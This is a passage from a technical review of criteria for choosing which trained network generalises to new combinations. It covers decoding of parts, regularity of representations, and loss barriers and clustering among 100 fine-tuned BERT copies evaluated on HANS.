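Redhardt and colleagues gave four image generators prompts from 27 families, such as an animal with food for eyes wearing an item of clothing. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether each picture contained the right parts, and a decoder to try to read the parts from the generator's activations. Prompt families with more readable parts tended to succeed more often, and how well the decoder could read the parts accounted for 49 to 76% of the variation in success rates, depending on the generator. This can help predict which prompts will fail, but it doesn't show which generator to choose, because the comparison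 is between prompt families within each generator.

### Readable parts that a network doesn't use

In one version of the module tasks, the networks received the strengths z directly, so the parts were perfectly readable from the input. Some of these networks still failed on withheld tasks, and in those networks z was no longer readable from deeper layers. A high score in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that a network will generalise compositionally. For the same reason, the researchers avoided layers of the image generators that connect directly to the prompt text.

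A network can have readable parts even in its last hidden layer and still give the wrong output. Suppose network A's output layer subtracts three times the second coordinate from the first, and outputs "cube" if the result is above 1. The red cylinder, red cube and green cylinder give 0, 2 and −3, so the network still classifies them correctly. The green cube gives 2 − 3 = −1, so the network classifies it as a cylinder. Its p-score is still 1, and a decoder can still read the shape perfectly from the first coordinate.

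A developer could check for this fault without a picture of a green cube. Adding the shift from cylinder to cube, (2, 0), to the green cylinder's point gives (2, 1), where a green cube should be. If the output layer still classifies that point as a cylinder, it isn't using the shape direction properly. Del Río and colleagues don't report such a test.

Redhardt and colleagues also prove a theorem about decodability. If a network gets more than a fraction 1 − δ of all answers right, and different tasks give sufficiently different outputs, then some function can recover the parts of at least a fraction $1 - \sqrt{\delta}$ of the tasks from their descriptions. For an accuracy of 99%, that is 90% of tasks. The theorem doesn't imply the converse, that a network with readable parts will succeed. It also concerns the descriptions that the network receives, and the function needn't be linear, so the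 evidence about linear decoding from hidden layers comes from the experiments.

### Data coverage and network size

In these experiments, networks generalised poorly if one module never occurred in training, or if the modules formed two groups that never mixed in the training tasks. In the second case, different sets of modules can produce identical training data but different outputs on tasks that mix the groups.

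Networks still did well with uneven module frequencies when every training task included at least one of a few popular modules. But performance dropped noticeably when some modules each occurred in only one training task, perhaps because a network can memorise a module that appears so rarely.

Generalisation also improved as the number of training tasks grew. The number needed for success rose more slowly than the number of possible tasks, so networks could learn larger families of tasks from a smaller share of them. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than multilayer perceptrons. Given enough data, larger networks consistently did better than smaller ones, even though they have more capacity to memorise.

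### Regularity in signals between two networks

*Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025), by the lead author of the 2021 work that introduced Gen Dev, studied how consistently networks represent the same part. Conklin began with pairs of networks that learn to communicate. A sender receives a meaning with a subject, a verb and an object, such as "Ollie loves Osgood", and turns it into a signal of up to six letters. A receiver must then reconstruct the meaning. With 25 options for each role, there are 15,625 meanings. Conklin used a version of the CFQ method to select 20% of them as a compositional test split.

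Regular signals always express the same part in the same way. Conklin measured four kinds of departure from this. One is *synonymy*, in which several letters can stand for the same part:

$$\text{synonymy} = \frac{H(\text{letter} \mid \text{part})}{\log 26}.$$

Here H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of one position in the signal. If "Ollie" is always A in the first position, synonymy is 0. If it is A half the time and B half the time, the entropy is 1 bit and synonymy is 1/4.7, or about 0.21. If all 26 letters are equally likely, synonymy is 1.

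Over 20 runs of the smallest networks, accuracy averaged 97.5% on ordinary test meanings and 72.9% on the compositional split. The second figure's confidence interval of ±7.1 points implies a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs, so a good selection criterion could have helped a lot. (These accuracies come from the epoch with the best compositional result, so they already involve oracle selection of the checkpoint.)

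Early in training, regularity strongly predicted accuracy on the compositional split. The link then weakened, so a researcher who examined only the finished networks could have missed it. Conklin suggests that signals have to be fairly regular before the receiver can interpret new ones, but that further regularity isn't necessary. Natural languages also contain synonyms and allow changes in word order, and people still understand new sentences.

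Choosing the finished network with the most regular signals would therefore be unreliable. Choosing early in training might work better, but the analysis doesn't test this, because it compares regularity with accuracy in the same period, not with final accuracy. Each period also covers 100 epochs, so part of the early link between regularity and accuracy could, as with the tree score, reflect progress over time instead of differences between runs.

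Regularity would also have been a poor guide for choosing network size, because small networks had the most regular signals but generalised worst. On a scale from 0 to 1, average variation in the signals was 0.50 for small networks, 0.56 for medium ones and 0.69 for large ones. Their accuracies on the compositional split were 72.9%, 82.1% and 81.3%.

### Regularity in hidden activations

Conklin then applied similar measures to the encoders of transformers trained on CFQ and SLOG. The method divides the range of each activation into equal-width bins and records which bin each value falls into. If Y is the bin, and the label is a word or a pair of neighbouring words, then

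$$\text{variation} = H(Y \mid \text{label}), \qquad \text{regularity} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid \text{label}).$$

Both are averages over all activations and labels. Regularity is high when the label reveals a lot about the activation.

Here is an invented example with one activation, four bins and two word pairs that each occur four times.

| | Bins for "who directed" | Bins for "who produced" | Variation | Regularity |
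|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network C | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Network D | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 bits | 0 bits |

In both networks, all four bins are equally common, so H(Y) is 2 bits. Knowing the word pair narrows the possibilities to two bins in network C but does not narrow them at all in network D. Conklin also measures disentanglement, which is how little the bins for one label overlap with those for all other labels. It is 1 in network C and 0 in network D.

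Across ten runs of the medium-sized transformer on CFQ, networks that separated word pairs better at the end of training also did better on new combinations. The correlation was 0.65 (p = 0.04) for separation and 0.61 (p = 0.06) for regularity. The networks differed only in their seeds, so this is the comparison a developer needs. Conklin calculated the measures on the training set using word pairs, so a developer could use the measures without labels for the parts or any new combinations.

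The evidence is weak, however. With ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.65 runs from about 0.03 to 0.91. Conklin also calculated several measures for words, parts of speech and word pairs, and reported those with the clearest effect. If ten independent measures had no real link to accuracy, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one had a p-value below 0.05.

Choosing between these runs could also gain little. Their accuracy on new combinations averaged 7.6%, and the confidence interval of ±0.4 points implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Picking the most accurate of ten runs would be expected to gain about 0.9 points over a random choice. With a correlation of 0.65, picking by word-pair separation would gain about 0.6 points, and the chosen network would still get more than 90% of the new questions wrong.

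The link was visible at the end of training on CFQ but not in the signalling experiment. This may be because the signals had already become regular enough to generalise, while the CFQ networks were still far from that point. The measures also differed, since the signalling experiment examined the letters that a network produced and the CFQ experiment examined hidden activations.

On CFQ, the networks reached near-perfect accuracy on familiar questions within about 1,000 steps, but only began to improve on new combinations about 10,000 steps later. The measures kept changing after validation accuracy had levelled off, with regularity rising for word pairs and falling for single words.

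The choice of label also matters when comparing models of different sizes. Larger transformers generalised better and separated word pairs better, but their representations of single words were less regular than those of smaller transformers. A developer who selected by single-word regularity would therefore have picked too small a model.

Measuring each activation separately can also miss readable parts. Suppose one label occurs at the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and another at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Neither coordinate alone gives any information about the label, so regularity is zero, even though the two coordinates together determine it. Conklin later introduced *soft entropy*, which measures many activations together. It scales every vector to length 1 and measures how close each one is to a set of random reference points. This also makes the measures practical for language models with up to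 12 billion parameters.

### Simplicity as a criterion

A compositional solution can be much simpler than a memorised one, which suggests choosing the simplest network that fits the data. For their module tasks, Redhardt and colleagues prove that a multilayer perceptron can approximate all tasks built from M modules with a number of neurons proportional to M, if the required precision is fixed. Memorising every task takes far more capacity as the number of tasks grows. For example, going from 16 modules to 32 doubles the neurons needed for the compositional solution, but multiplies the number of possible sets of three modules by almost nine, from 560 to 4,960.

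This result doesn't provide a way to rank trained networks. Candidates that differ only in their seed have the same number of neurons, so a developer would need to measure the simplicity of what each one has learned. Weight norm is one rough measure, but it didn't identify the best depth in Murty and colleagues' grammar experiments.

Making the network smaller didn't produce a compositional solution either. When del Río and colleagues reduced the length of the network's internal vectors from 256 to 32 on the 8-colour data, accuracy on new combinations fell from 0.6% to zero, and accuracy on familiar ones fell from 99.6% to 90.8%. On the 216-colour data, doubling the length to 512 raised accuracy on new combinations from 90.0% to 93.5%. Redhardt and colleagues' larger networks also generalised better. These results count against small size as a selection criterion, but they don't count against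 simplicity, because a large network can still learn a simple function.

Entropy comes closer to measuring description length because it is the average number of bits needed to record which bin an activation falls into. In Conklin's CFQ and SLOG experiments, the entropy of each activation fell slowly after networks had mastered the familiar examples, and accuracy on new combinations began to rise during the same phase. Larger networks had lower entropy per activation and generalised better. However, these results compare training steps and network sizes. The correlations Conklin reports across seeds are for the regularity and separation of word pairs, not for entropy.

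## One hundred copies of BERT: grouping networks by the loss between them

Tree-structuredness and the other representation measures score one network at a time. Another approach compares trained networks by blending the weights of two of them in varying proportions and measuring the loss of each blend on in-distribution data. Blends of networks that follow similar rules tend to have low loss, so developers can use this method to group candidates without any examples of new combinations. Researchers tried it on copies of BERT, an early transformer language model from Google.

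### Equal on MNLI, far apart on HANS

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, the dataset that Boglioni and colleagues also used. Models trained on MNLI learn to judge whether one sentence (the premise) implies, or entails, another (the hypothesis). The copies all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. Their accuracies on MNLI's development set, which was not used in training, ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%.

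The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a dataset that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built for *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) to expose shortcuts. One shortcut, the *lexical overlap heuristic*, is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. It gives the wrong answer when the premise is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctor". On subject-object swaps like this one, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

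The table shows the results (%) for all five kinds of sentence pair on which the lexical overlap heuristic fails.

| Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9 | 33 | 67 |
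| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Averaged over the five kinds, the copies scored between 5% and 55%, with a mean of 28%. Choosing a copy at random therefore leaves an expected selection gap of about 27 points, and 47 points on the swaps alone. Every copy failed on the passive sentences.

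The copies scored 93 to 98% on overlapping pairs for which "entailment" was correct, whereas a guessing network would get half of those wrong. This suggests that the score of 55% was not due to guessing, even though it is close to chance for two possible answers.

### A tie at 84%

The swap fits the definition of compositional generalisation fairly well. The words and sentence pattern are familiar, and the answer depends on which noun fills which role. A network that treats a sentence as an unordered set of words can't tell the two sentences apart. But the swap fits the definition less closely than COGS does, because nobody withheld particular combinations from MNLI or from BERT's pretraining text.

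On most of the earlier tasks, networks tied on validation because they made almost no errors. The BERT copies still made errors on 16% of the development set, but these errors revealed little about word order. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 copies got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong. Some of the 526 have doubtful labels, and others require counting or knowing how long a forearm is.

Very few MNLI examples test the lexical overlap heuristic. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) found that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 2,380 of about 392,000 training examples. Of these, 2,139 are entailments and 241 are not, so the heuristic is right 90% of the time when it applies. If the development set had the same proportions, it would contain about six pairs on which the heuristic fails. Getting all six wrong would lower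 a copy's accuracy by 0.06 percentage points, much less than the 1.2-point range across the copies.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that the loss has many low points that fit the training data about equally well, so small random differences decide which one a training run reaches. They suggest using networks with a stronger built-in preference for the right rule, or training data that cover more kinds of sentence. If they are right, the loss between finished copies could also be used to compare them, because copies at different low points should have a region of higher loss between them.

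### Loss along the line between two networks

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for such regions between the same 100 copies. For two networks with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, they calculated blends

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

at intervals of 0.1. If a weight is 2 in network A and 4 in network B, for example, it is 3.4 in the blend with α = 0.3. Each blend is a complete network, and the researchers measured its loss on 512 random examples from the MNLI validation data.

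A rise in loss between the two networks is a *barrier*. Its height is

$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \max_\alpha\,\bigl[L(\theta_\alpha) - \alpha L(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\bigr],$$

which compares each blend with the loss it would have if the loss changed at a constant rate from one network to the other. Two networks are *linearly connected* if there is no barrier between them.

Barrier height can miss a rise in loss in the middle of the line if the loss falls first. Here are invented losses for five points on a line.

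| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

No blend does worse than the two original networks, so the barrier height is zero, even though the line crosses two separate low points. Juneja and colleagues therefore use the *convexity gap*, which is the greatest barrier height on any segment of the line:

$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \max_{\beta,\,\gamma}\ \mathrm{BH}(\theta_\beta, \theta_\gamma).$$

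In the example, the loss is 0.30 at both ends of the segment from α = 0.25 to α = 0.75 and rises to 0.40 between them, so the convexity gap is 0.10.

### From distances to groups

Juneja and colleagues calculated the convexity gap for every pair of copies and treated it as a distance. They then used *spectral clustering*, which represents each network as a point, places networks with small distances between them close together, and splits the points into groups. Neither step used HANS. The MNLI copies fell into groups of 88 and 12.

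The researchers repeated the procedure on two other tasks. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on QQP, where the network decides whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates, and tested them on PAWS-QQP, which contains questions with rearranged words. They also fine-tuned 48 copies on CoLA, where the network judges whether a sentence is acceptable English, and tested them on examples from different linguistics papers. On CoLA, the smaller group contained only one copy.

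| Test | Measure | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI validation | Accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS, lexical overlap | Accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP validation | F1 score | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| PAWS-QQP | F1 score | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, familiar sources | Matthews correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA, unfamiliar sources | Matthews correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 |

(All three measures are higher for better networks. The F1 score balances missed duplicates against false alarms, and the Matthews correlation is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers.)

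The groups differ clearly in HANS accuracy, but they overlap. The best of the 12 copies in the smaller group scored about 16%. Accuracy in the larger group had a standard deviation of 11 points, so if it is roughly normally distributed, eight or nine of the 88 copies would score 16% or lower. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), a later study of the same copies, therefore overstates the match when it describes grouping by connectivity as essentially equivalent to grouping by HANS accuracy.

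Networks in the larger group are more likely to make one kind of mistake, which is to assume that a premise entails any complete clause inside it. For example, they may conclude from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept. Making this mistake requires recognising clauses, but the smaller group seems to treat a sentence more like a set of words. A developer whose users write many conditional sentences might therefore prefer the smaller group.

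The convexity gap predicted HANS accuracy better than two other measures of the loss. Distances based on barrier height had a correlation of only −0.49 with HANS accuracy. *Sharpness*, how much the loss can rise when the weights change slightly, was also a weaker predictor, although some researchers expect networks with low sharpness to generalise better.

### Choosing a group and choosing a network

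The convexity gap is the same in both directions, so it does not show which group generalises. Picking the larger group would have worked on MNLI and QQP but not on CoLA, where the outlier beat the average of the other copies by 2.6 standard deviations on unfamiliar sources. A developer therefore has to test at least one member on new combinations, preferably one from each group. On MNLI, a random member of the larger group would score higher on the overlap pairs than a random member of the smaller group about 96% of the time, again assuming roughly normal distributions.

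However, restricting the choice to the better group improves the expected score surprisingly little. A copy picked at random from all 100 scores about 27.6% on the overlap pairs, and one picked from the better group, which is also the larger, scores 30.1%. The best copy scores 55%, so grouping reduces the expected gap to the best copy only from about 27 points to 25. The gain is small because most copies were already in the better group and most of the variation is within it.

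The distances also help distinguish copies within the better group, because those near the border behave more like the other group. Juneja and colleagues measured how much closer each copy was to one group's centre than to the other's. This measure's correlation with HANS accuracy had a magnitude of 0.65 when they evaluated the blends on 256 examples, and more with 512. Picking the copy deepest inside the better group might therefore gain more than 2.5 points, but they didn't test this selection rule.

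Choosing the copy with the highest validation accuracy would also have avoided the smaller, worse group on MNLI. The copies' validation scores were close, but the best copy in that group scored about 84.2%, below the larger group's average. On QQP, validation scores separated the groups more clearly than PAWS-QQP scores did. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that on MNLI the groups differ more distinctly on HANS than on validation. The groups had practically equal validation scores only on CoLA, where the evidence for better generalisation comes from a single copy.

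A developer with labelled examples of new combinations could score every candidate on them, as with Gen Dev. Running 100 networks on 100 sentences takes far less computing than comparing every pair of networks. Grouping makes more sense when each test takes a lot of work, for instance because people have to judge the outputs. The developer can then test a few networks from each group and discard the worse group without testing the rest of it.

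The method might also save training time, because a developer could stop unpromising runs if the groups are visible early enough. Juneja and colleagues followed the QQP copies at three stages of fine-tuning. Copies in the smaller group that were close to the border could drift towards the larger group, but those near the centre became more firmly settled. Longer training would probably not have helped these central copies, although it helped a lot on COGS. Convexity gaps on the training loss also predicted HANS accuracy well, so the developer wouldn't need separate validation data.

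### Shared pretraining

Blending makes sense only if a weight in a given position does the same job in both networks. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network usually meet this condition, but networks trained from different random weights may not. Suppose a tiny network computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x).$$

With weights (1, −1), the network outputs the absolute value of x. With weights (−1, 1), it does the same, because the two units have only swapped places. Averaging the two sets of weights gives (0, 0), and the resulting network outputs zero for every input. The loss barrier between the two original networks is therefore high, even though they compute the same function in the same way.

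In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) argue that two networks without a linear connection use dissimilar mechanisms, meaning that they don't ignore the same changes to the input. The small example shows that this can hold only after accounting for the order of the units. Juneja and colleagues tried to align the units within each of BERT's attention heads and found them already aligned, so differences in order probably don't explain the barriers between their networks.

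For the lookup-table networks, or the Transformers trained from scratch on COGS, a developer would have to align the candidates before measuring the loss between them. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that linear connections typically require either a shared early part of training or alignment. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends alignment to more of the weight changes that leave a transformer's function unchanged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies alignment methods to independently trained language models. These methods make comparison possible, but a barrier may remain because the alignment was imperfect.

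Shared pretraining doesn't guarantee clear groups either. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its copies did much better on HANS and formed no clear groups, even though the barriers between them were about as high as those between the BERT copies. The groups also largely disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's classifier by itself before fine-tuning the whole network.

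In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks that were identical except for a small change to the weights at one point in training, then measured the loss barrier between the trained networks. When networks were trained from scratch, changing a single weight early on was enough to create a barrier. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable during fine-tuning, but stability varied greatly between tasks, and further pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. RoBERTa's lack of groups may therefore not hold for newer models.

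### The cost of comparing pairs

One hundred networks form 4,950 pairs. With nine blends per pair and 512 examples per blend, a full comparison takes about 23 million evaluations. Juneja and colleagues report that each comparison of 100 copies took 114 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one graphics processor), while fine-tuning the 100 QQP copies took about 500. On CoLA, comparing the 48 copies took about 28 GPU-hours, nearly three times as long as training them.

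Comparing fewer networks takes much less compute. Ten networks form only 45 pairs, which would take about one GPU-hour at the same rate. But a small set may not show the groups. If 12% of runs end up in the smaller group, a set of ten runs will include none of them 28% of the time. Often it will include only one, which is hard to tell from an ordinary outlier.

The straight-line distance between two networks' weights takes much less compute to measure than the barrier, because it requires no blends or data. On MNLI, it also produced clear groups that predicted HANS accuracy. However, Kwok and colleagues found that the distance and the barrier are strongly correlated in some settings and not in others, so a developer can't rely on the distance as a substitute.

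### Variation between runs of newer language models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds when fine-tuning large models, because fine-tuning them is expensive. Existing comparisons show that the seed still matters. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of one fine-tuning setup for reasoning in Greek. One run averaged 76.2% across the tests and scored 56.2% on logic, while another averaged 68.7% and scored 35.6% on logic. Both wrote their reasoning entirely in Greek, so checking the language would not have revealed the difference. The weaker run failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% for the stronger run, so part of the gap may come from formatting.

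*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five seeds for each fine-tuned model. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a Llama model with about a billion parameters ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. Neither of these studies separately tests new combinations of familiar parts, so they confirm that fine-tuning runs vary, but not that they vary in the way the BERT copies did.

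Some differences between runs are visible on familiar data. Zhou, Savova and Wang (*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, 2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, accuracy had a standard deviation of 12.8 points, so ordinary validation could easily identify the failed runs. On QQP the standard deviation was only 0.07 points, yet pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 4% of the examples.

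Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* describes a similar contrast between two sizes of BERT, each fine-tuned 1,000 times on the paraphrase test MRPC. For the smaller size, true accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 0.21 points between runs, and the 15% of runs with the highest validation accuracy scored 0.09 points above the average run on the test set. For the larger size, the standard deviation was 2.08 points, and validation accuracy predicted test accuracy better.

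McCoy and colleagues started every copy from the same pretrained BERT weights and conjectured that the copies would vary more if the pretraining were repeated for each one. Later results make this plausible for small models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), networks trained on addition with different seeds split into two groups, one that succeeded on longer numbers and one that failed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined ten pretraining seeds at each of five sizes of the language model Pythia, up to 410 million parameters, and found that abilities appeared suddenly and at random when a network learned certain attention patterns. Larger models may vary less. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the next-word predictions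 of larger models grew more alike again late in pretraining, while those of the smallest models never did.

Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026) tested barriers as a sign of generalisation by comparing languages instead of seeds. In *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, they fine-tuned three language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters by training *adapters*, small sets of extra weights. They trained one adapter on English examples and another on the same kind of examples in a second language, then measured accuracy in the second language along the line between the two adapters' weights. The adapters were mostly connected on sentence inference and question answering, where English training carried over well, and mostly unconnected on mathematics.

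This is weaker evidence for a link between connection and generalisation than it seems. Lee and colleagues count two adapters as connected only if the English one also matches the other's accuracy, so part of the link holds by definition. The results on mathematics come from only four pairs of model and language, because in the other 23 pairs the second-language adapter did worse than the original model. In two of the four, accuracy dipped between the adapters, although both scored about the same in the second language. In the other two, accuracy rose steadily from the English adapter to the second-language one, so the English adapter was worse even though there was no dip. A developer who rejected adapters because of a dip would have rejected the two English adapters that generalised better.
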